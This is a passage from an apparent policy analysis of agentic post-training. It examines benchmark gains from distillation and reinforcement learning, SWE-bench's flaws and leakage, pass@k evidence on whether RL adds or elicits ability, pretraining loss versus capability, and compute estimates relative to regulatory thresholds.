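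Distillation added at most 51.6 points, reinforcement learning 3.6 and selection 9.4. The distillation figure is the least certain because the 6.2% was measured with a different scaffold, OpenHands, so the gain includes any effect of changing scaffolds. The reinforcement learning gain is small, but it was measured on a model that had already imitated thousands of good attempts. DeepSWE and Golubev's model, which had no teacher, gained five times as much. Song and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a weaker student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, and raised its score by 5.8 points, from 27.6% to 33.4%.

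Distillation has since grown in scale. The supervised stage in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 recorded attempts, most of them by GLM-5.2, covering web search and office work as well as software. For premise 1, a distilled agent is still a product of post-training, but its skill comes from the teacher, so the origin of its agency depends on how the teacher was trained. For premise 2, someone who can copy a good agent's behaviour may need little or no reinforcement learning.

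### The same weights in different scaffolds

Separating the effect of training from the effect of the scaffold requires running both the original and the trained model in several scaffolds. *ReTerm* (2026) does this for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and a version of it trained for command-line work. It tests them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a Linux command line.

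| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 20.2% | 34.8% | 14.6 |
| Terminus-2 | 22.5% | 32.6% | 10.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 19.1% | 25.8% | 6.7 |
| OpenHands | 15.7% | 28.1% | 12.4 |

The trained model did better in its worst scaffold (25.8%) than the untrained model did in its best (22.5%), so a better scaffold could not have replaced the training. The gain shrank by more than half in mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to the tools it practised with. There were only 89 tasks, so each is worth more than a percentage point and small differences between the rows mean little.

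The scaffold matters most when someone compares scores from different sources. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own test runs on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In February 2026 it made a major upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits, then re-tested key models, and their scores rose significantly.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

SWE-bench Verified was also losing credibility by then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes faulty tests and leaked answers. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

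The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the bug report. In one of these tasks, the human fix resolved three issues in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

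The answers had leaked because the tasks come from popular public projects, whose code AI developers use for pretraining. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three leading models about every task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the reviewers had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the correct release in which that parameter first appeared.

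OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found less leakage. Epoch AI's page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also says that scores had bunched together. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model scored 73.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the two are further apart on broader tests.

These problems do more damage to rankings of leading models than to the experiments of 2025. In a before-and-after comparison, both scores come from the same pretrained model, so any memorised fixes raise both. Wei and colleagues and the DeepSWE team also kept the benchmark's projects out of their reinforcement learning. Training might still make a model better at using fixes it partly remembers, but Golubev's model gained about 17 points on the June tasks from SWE-rebench, and memory of an older benchmark cannot explain that.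 OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. These matter much more for a model scoring near 80% than for one that has climbed from 11% to 39%.

### Two companies build on Kimi

In 2026 two companies that sell coding tools applied this training to much larger open models from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on data that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning in a close copy of its own product.

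Cursor's main test is CursorBench, a private set of tasks from its engineers' work sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart. The instructions are also shorter and vaguer than in those benchmarks. In one task, the user complains that a program reports failure after three tries even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with logs full of unrelated warnings and trace the fault to a bug in a build tool.

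On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, above Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and just below GPT-5.4 (63.9%). Cursor wrote this test and ran it in the scaffold Composer had trained in, which gave its own model an advantage. On the public Terminal-Bench, K2.5 scored 47.3% and Composer 2 scored 61.7% in Cursor's scaffold, though Moonshot reported 50.8% for K2.5.

Composer 2's gain over K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual depends on the K2.5 baseline. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, which is 8.6 points above K2.5's score in Cursor's scaffold (65.1%) but only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot reported (73.0%).

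Composer 2's code-heavy continued pretraining probably contributed to its score, along with reinforcement learning. To study the effect of continued pretraining, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards.

Further training kept improving the same starting model. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor went back to the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint for Composer 2.5, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and reached 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. An outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

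Cursor is an outsider in that it did not build Kimi, but it is a large company. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts its annual revenue near $2.6 billion. The report covers SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion and notes that the two companies were already training Composer together on the Colossus supercomputer.

Cognition's SWE-2, released in September 2026, started from a model that was further along in training. That model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning for agentic coding. Cognition published these scores for K3, SWE-2 and two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark DeepSWE 1.1 is separate from the model called DeepSWE.

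| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers could merge the agent's code without changes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders use hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, which include style and the project's conventions. Code that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The Main subset contains the 100 hardest tasks.

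Cognition created this benchmark, so it was in effect grading its own model. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and that the grading passes bad code far less often than SWE-bench Pro's does. The table also offers some reassurance, since SWE-2 gained 5.8 points on FrontierCode and between 4.5 and 5.8 on the other three tests, so its gain on the company's own benchmark does not stand out.

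The five-point gain is much smaller than DeepSWE's 19, but it measures what more agentic training adds to a model that Moonshot had already trained into a strong agent.

### The hardest tasks

SWE-2 is ahead of the best closed models or within a few points of them on three of the four benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it solves less than half as many tasks as Fable 5.1. Size and money do not guarantee a good result on Terminal-Bench 4, since xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 20.3%, below both SWE-2 and K3.

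Other recent experiments also show large gains on tasks within the model's reach and small gains on the hardest tasks. In *CodeMidas* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks derived from existing source code raised a model's score from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) starts with a model that already passed two-thirds of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training eliminated 45% of its remaining failures on that benchmark, including in a scaffold not used in training. On Terminal-Bench 4, training increased the number of tasks the same model solved from zero to five out of 66.

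The starting model seems to matter more on such tasks than the outsider's training does. Cognition also used reinforcement learning to train its previous model, SWE-1.7, from a starting model about a third of K3's size. SWE-1.7 scored 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 4, while K3 scored 21.5% before Cognition trained it. K3 differs from the older model in both its pretraining and Moonshot's agentic training, so we can't tell from this comparison which made the difference.

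These results give premise 1 solid but limited support. Two groups each took a released model they had not built and, without a stronger teacher, roughly doubled or tripled its success rate on multi-step tasks. But those models had already had some post-training and could solve a tenth to a quarter of the tasks beforehand. The experiments therefore show that agentic post-training can turn a poor agent into a useful one, but not how much of the ability was already there. They also do not show that an outsider can match frontier models on every benchmark. In Cognition's comparison, only models from Anthropic and OpenAI solved more than half of Terminal-Bench 4.

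## Does the training add ability or draw it out?

The before-and-after scores don't show where a trained agent's ability comes from. The starting model may already have been able to fix a given bug once in fifty attempts, and reinforcement learning made it succeed most of the time. Or the starting model may have been unable to fix the bug in any realistic number of attempts, and the training added that ability.

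The usefulness of a model register depends on whether post-training adds ability or draws it out. If post-training only draws out abilities the base model already has, an authority that registers the base model and tests it thoroughly has in effect examined every agent that could later be built from it. If post-training adds ability, the register entry goes out of date when someone trains the model further, and tests of the base model understate what agents built from it can do.

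### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@64 gives a rough idea of how many of the tasks the model can solve at all.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A model solves 60 of them one time in five and never solves the other 40, so its pass@1 is 12%. Its pass@64 is 60%, because 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success on each of the 60 tasks. Training could change this model in several ways:

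| | What the model solves | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 tasks, each 20% of the time | 12% | 60% |
| Ability drawn out | The same 60, each 60% of the time | 36% | 60% |
| Ability drawn out and added | The same, plus 10 new tasks, each 5% of the time | 36.5% | 69.6% |
| Ability drawn out but narrowed | 50 of the 60, each 80% of the time | 40% | 50% |

An ordinary benchmark score hardly registers the ten new tasks, and it ranks the narrowed model first.

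To estimate pass@k for one task, researchers run the model n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. If two of eight attempts fix the blank-date bug, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

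### Problems with a single answer

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that the training draws ability out. It compares open models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and image problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell, as the last row of the table shows.

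A model that makes many attempts at a maths problem can reach the right answer by luck, even when its reasoning is wrong. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The untrained and trained models had each solved 25 of these. The untrained model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is an even weaker explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

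The researchers also checked how likely the untrained models were to write the trained models' solutions, and found that these solutions were already within the range of what the untrained models produced. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model, could solve problems beyond its base model's range.

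Whether a problem is beyond a model's range depends on the number of attempts allowed. A language model picks its tokens at random, so every possible text has at least a tiny probability, and with astronomically many attempts even a program that picked tokens without regard to the problem would produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on numbers of attempts that a laboratory can practically run, such as 128 or 1,024.

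Yue and colleagues' conclusion is disputed even for problems of this sort. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reaches the opposite conclusion. Yue and colleagues restricted their claim to current methods, and named longer training and interaction over many turns as possible ways past the limit.

SWE-Master, the bug-fixing agent that Song and colleagues trained, shows a similar pattern on multi-step tasks. With one attempt per task, reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the score the agent had reached by learning from stronger models. When a second model chose among eight attempts, the gain shrank to 0.6 points (70.8% with reinforcement learning and 70.2% without). This test is only approximate, because the second model sometimes passed over successful attempts, which could hide a difference between the two versions.

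### Tasks with many steps

Agents may differ from models that answer maths questions because improvements on each step compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts, and its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (pass@64) is 6%. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task in 60% of attempts, and pass@64 rises to nearly 100%. Training has drawn out the model's existing ability to do each step, and in doing so has added the ability to complete the whole task.

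In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on agents with a search tool. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on the same 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked examples. They then tested each model on 100 questions of each type, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching per attempt. Some questions needed two independent searches. Others needed a second search that depended on the first, such as a question about the nationality of a film's director that named only the film. Maths problems, with no search tool, served as a control.

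| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the starting model and the reinforcement-trained model scored almost the same with few attempts, and the gap widened as the attempts increased, the reverse of the pattern in maths. But the effect is small. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and the starting model solved one that the trained model missed. On the maths problems, which neither model had trained on, each solved three that the other missed, so chance alone can move a few problems either way.

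Zhai and colleagues also examined how the model improved. After training, it searched for much the same things as before but used the results better, and it favoured the existing strategies that more often led to a right answer. This fits the arithmetic of the ten-step task, in which a model that uses its old skills better can complete new tasks.

In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, imitation made the model worse at searches that depended on earlier ones, whereas Yue and colleagues found that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve. The source of the examples may explain the difference, since Zhai and colleagues built theirs from the dataset's annotations instead of taking them from a stronger model's attempts.

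*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides broader support. Its trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and further tests covered two other models with about 8 billion weights and two more training algorithms. The tasks included a simple game called FrozenLake and programming over several turns.

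Cursor reports a similar result for a far larger model. During the reinforcement learning of Composer 2, the average score and the best-of-K score both rose steadily, on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* treats this as a sign that the training did more than shift probability among solutions the model already had. The strength of that evidence depends on K. In the maths experiments, trained models were also ahead at small k, and the base models overtook them only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a rise in best-of-8, for instance, could mean either that training added ability or that it drew out what was already there.

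For single-answer problems, the evidence mostly suggests that the training draws out ability the model already has. For long tasks with tools, the evidence leans towards the training adding ability, but much of that evidence comes from small models.

The term "starting model" also covers models at different stages of training, which complicates matters for a regulator. In their maths tests, Yue and colleagues started from models that had only been pretrained. For programming they used models that had already had some post-training, as did Zhai and colleagues and the teams behind the first bug-fixing agents. If reinforcement learning draws out an ability that such a model already had, part of that ability may have come from the earlier post-training.

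### Same pretraining loss, different ability

In late 2026 two laboratories published figures that also bear on this question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that most later methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the figures cover 13 models and that OpenAI measured the losses on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

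Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40.5%, and a loss of 0.876 means about 41.6%.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. He compared the losses of both companies' models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these values:

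| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other three OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

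The same pattern holds over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

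- The losses of the two companies are on different scales. Each measures on its own data, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.
- Anthropic tested the Claude models in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public versions. This distorts comparisons between the companies more than those within one company.
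- Outsiders cannot reproduce the index. According to *Epoch AI*, an entry in a third-party collection of notes, it rests mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index on which it is based.
- Equal loss does not prove that two models share the same pretraining. OpenAI's test text is a small sample of code, and two models could predict it equally well and differ elsewhere.

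A more basic limit is that the index measures general ability, and work over many steps with tools is only part of that. It also reflects how the models perform in ordinary use, which is closer to pass@1 than to pass@64. Someone who believes the training draws ability out can therefore accept every number in the table and still argue that GPT-4o's base model would have reached o3's answers, given enough attempts. But the figures do show that a regulator who knew only the pretraining loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3 and could not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1.

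### What a better base model contributes

Lower loss does help, however. GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model, so better pretraining is a likely reason. Loss and ability also moved together in more recent Claude models. 机器之心 reports that the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3 between Fable 5 in June 2026 and an unreleased internal model in November. Even among these models, the match is loose. An internal model from August had a lower loss than the released Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4). Anthropic's post-training may also have improved over those months, so pretraining may not explain the whole rise.

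Cursor tested this dependence on the starting model more directly with three copies of a smaller Qwen model, and the copies with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher reward after it. But three copies of one model are weak evidence for a general law. Cursor also compared the rewards after a fixed number of updates, which measures how fast a model learns but not necessarily how much it can learn. Cursor still relied on the same idea when it chose Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2, partly based on how well the model predicted Cursor's own code.

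The update rule may explain this. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, and a model that predicts code well will succeed by chance more often. On this view, pretraining determines how capable the model is at the start and how quickly it improves, while reinforcement learning produces the improvement. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it.

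Pretraining may also matter more now than it did when o1 and o3 appeared. Cotra and Denain calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The evidence that later training produced nearly all the gains comes from a period when pretraining was barely improving.

### What a regulator can learn from the base model

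Testing a base model can reveal what it knows and what it can already do some of the time. Such tests are useful as a warning because later training can turn occasional successes into routine ones. If a model completes a dangerous task in three of 64 attempts, an authority should assume that someone can train it to do so reliably.

A test with no successes gives much less reassurance. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, yet even that rate would give reinforcement learning an occasional success to start from. On a task with many steps, the starting rate could be far lower even if the model can do each step. More attempts would make the test less likely to miss an ability, but each attempt by an agent can take over an hour, and testers need a reliable way to recognise success. Software tests provide one for bug fixes, but many harmful tasks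 have no equivalent.

Pretraining loss costs much less to measure and helps forecast how well a model will respond to further training, but an authority cannot use it to predict which abilities will appear. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

An authority would learn more if it gave the model some agentic training before testing it, but the results would show only what that one training method can produce. A later developer might train for longer, build better environments, or distil a stronger model that did not exist at the time of the test.

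## How much computing the training takes

Premise 2 is that agentic post-training can use little compute relative to the thresholds. Known cases range from about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the EU's threshold, to runs that probably passed that threshold on their own. Few developers publish a total, so nearly every figure below is an estimate.

### Two ways to estimate

The first method starts from the model:

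training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × N × D

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. To process one token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more operations per weight.

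Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so N counts only the weights used for each token. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them per token, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). The formulas leave out the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes substantial in long texts.

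The second method starts from the hardware:

FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. A common assumption for large training runs is 40%. Peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit ones.

### Why rollouts use so much of it

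In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the text it trains on, whereas in pretraining the text already exists. For a model with N parameters, generating each token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. If the training uses every token once, generation takes a quarter of the total operations.

In practice, generation often takes a larger share of the computing, because many rollouts contribute nothing to training. When all eight attempts at fixing a bug fail, the weights do not change, but generating the attempts still used computing. If a developer discards half of the rollouts before the update, generation takes 4N operations for every token used in training, or 40% of the total. If it discards three quarters, the share is 57%.

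Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations. During an update, the chips can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. During generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every new token and are idle much of the time. Suppose generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, and utilisation is 10% in generation and 40% in the updates. Generation then takes 57% of the chip time. An agent also waits for its commands and tests to run, which can lower utilisation further. The hardware method is therefore less reliable for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, since an assumed utilisation of 40% can be far too high.

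### A cheap run

Together AI trained DeepSWE on 64 H100 chips over six days. At 40% utilisation, that gives

64 × 518,400 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Training the starting model, Qwen3-32B, took far more computing. Its developer, Alibaba, reported pretraining the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens of text, so pretraining took about 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning that nearly doubled the model's score on bug fixing added about 0.2% to this. About 760 such reinforcement learning runs would together use 10^25 FLOP. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, one run would cost between $18,000 and $28,000.

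Even 0.2% is probably too high. The training made 200 updates with 512 rollouts each, or 102,400 rollouts. If every rollout had filled the 64,000 tokens that the team allowed in its tests, generating and learning from them would have taken about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP by the first method. The chips would then have averaged only 5% of their peak speed. Long texts require extra work, and including it would raise the 5%, though probably not to 40%.

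Distillation can take even less computing. Yang and colleagues trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Together AI's comparison of open agents, it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, two percentage points less than DeepSWE. If each attempt was 32,000 tokens long and the training went through them three times, training took about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1% of the hardware estimate for DeepSWE. This figure excludes all the computing that went into Claude.

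### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from January 2025, is a middle case, though now an old one. It learned to reason at length before answering, mostly on problems with a single checkable answer, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, based on about 147,000 hours at $2 an hour on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Assuming 40% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 16 times the estimate for DeepSWE and 2% of the EU's threshold. Pretraining the base model had taken about 2.7 million chip-hours, so turning it into R1 added 5–6%.

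Outside estimates can be far off. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained without worked examples, took 20% as much compute as pretraining the base model. DeepSeek's own figure was about 101,000 chip-hours, or roughly 4% of pretraining. An outsider who estimates compute from rollouts has to guess how many there were and how long they ran, and errors in the two guesses multiply.

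### Expensive runs

Cursor used more compute to train Composer than Moonshot had used to train the base model. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that, according to Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson, about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, which is about three times as much. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI reports that Cursor's share was 85%, nearly six times the base model's.

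Turning these shares into totals requires the base model's compute. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens, then continued with about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. The better assumption is therefore 30 trillion tokens, but Cursor may have counted only one of the two stages. With 32 billion active weights, the first formula gives these estimates, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

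| | Base model counted at 15 trillion tokens | Base model counted at 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, pretraining | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Composer 2, Cursor's training | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Composer 2, total | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's training | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Composer 2.5, total | 1.9 | 3.8 |

On either assumption, Cursor used more than 10^25 FLOP to train Composer 2.5, not counting the base model's training. That conclusion is fairly safe but not certain, because Cursor did not explain how it measured the shares. If it compared chip time rather than operations, the true figure would be lower, because generating outputs uses chips inefficiently. Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2 also includes continued pretraining on code, so not all of it was reinforcement learning. Handy AI reports that Cursor plans to train its next model with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times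 as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that would be 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Agentic post-training is therefore not always a small final step. In proportion to the base model, Composer 2.5's training was about 3,000 times as large as DeepSWE's. The large runs do not refute premise 2, which requires only that somebody can make a capable agent with little compute, but they leave open how capable such an agent can be. DeepSWE was a good open agent for mid-2025, but it never came near the best closed models.

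A run that uses little compute might achieve more with a better starting model. Kimi K2.5 uses about as many weights per token as Qwen3-32B has in total, so by the formulas above, DeepSWE's 102,400 rollouts would still take near 10^22 FLOP on K2.5, though the developer would need more chips to hold its trillion weights. K2.5 already works as an agent. It is unclear how much the run would add, since K2.5 has fewer easy improvements left than Qwen3-32B had.

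### Growth at the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that leading laboratories were increasing the compute for this kind of reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. The reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, which Epoch AI takes to be o1's base model.

Growing tenfold every five months means growing about 250-fold a year, which no company can keep up for long. If reasoning training started at 10% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining within months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the company's total computing budget.

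More recent figures suggest a slower but still steep rise. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. According to SemiAnalysis estimates that Lambert showed, the share of the two companies' compute that went to post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55% over nearly the same period. Together, these figures imply that spending on such training grew seven- to tenfold a year, though the calculation treats a share of compute as a share of spending and rests partly on projections.

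Longer tasks account for part of the growth. Lambert thinks rollouts with a median length of an hour or more probably contain millions of tokens each. Suppose a model with 32 billion active weights makes a million rollouts a day of a million tokens each. Generating the rollouts and learning from them would take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the training would pass 10^25 FLOP in 39 days. A million rollouts a day is realistic. The Microsoft AI chart that Lambert reproduces covers that many from one day, although many of those were short.

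Lambert, who has spent years building open post-training methods, concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible. He compares the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023, and thinks that outsiders could catch up again with a lot of funding and commitment. Complete post-training covers conversation, mathematics, web research, software and much else, because a frontier laboratory trains one model for all of them. Someone who only wants an agent that fixes bugs, or one that breaks into computers, can skip most of that. Lambert's view is therefore evidence that an outsider can't cheaply match a leading laboratory's model across the board, but much weaker evidence that an outsider can't cheaply train a specialist agent.

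### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the rescinded American order. These included some models that advanced the frontier. Some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that people outside the company tend to overestimate its training compute, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

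McCandlish later clarified on X that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This matters because a total for pretraining alone would not have ruled out very large reinforcement learning runs on top.

"Most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less than that. Before the disclosure, he had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about as much computing as 50,000 H100 chips could supply, and he has now halved that estimate.

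Anthropic had expected faster growth. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Mollick added this to an article he had already published, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted it. Nearly two years later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

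According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its internal research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use huge amounts of it.

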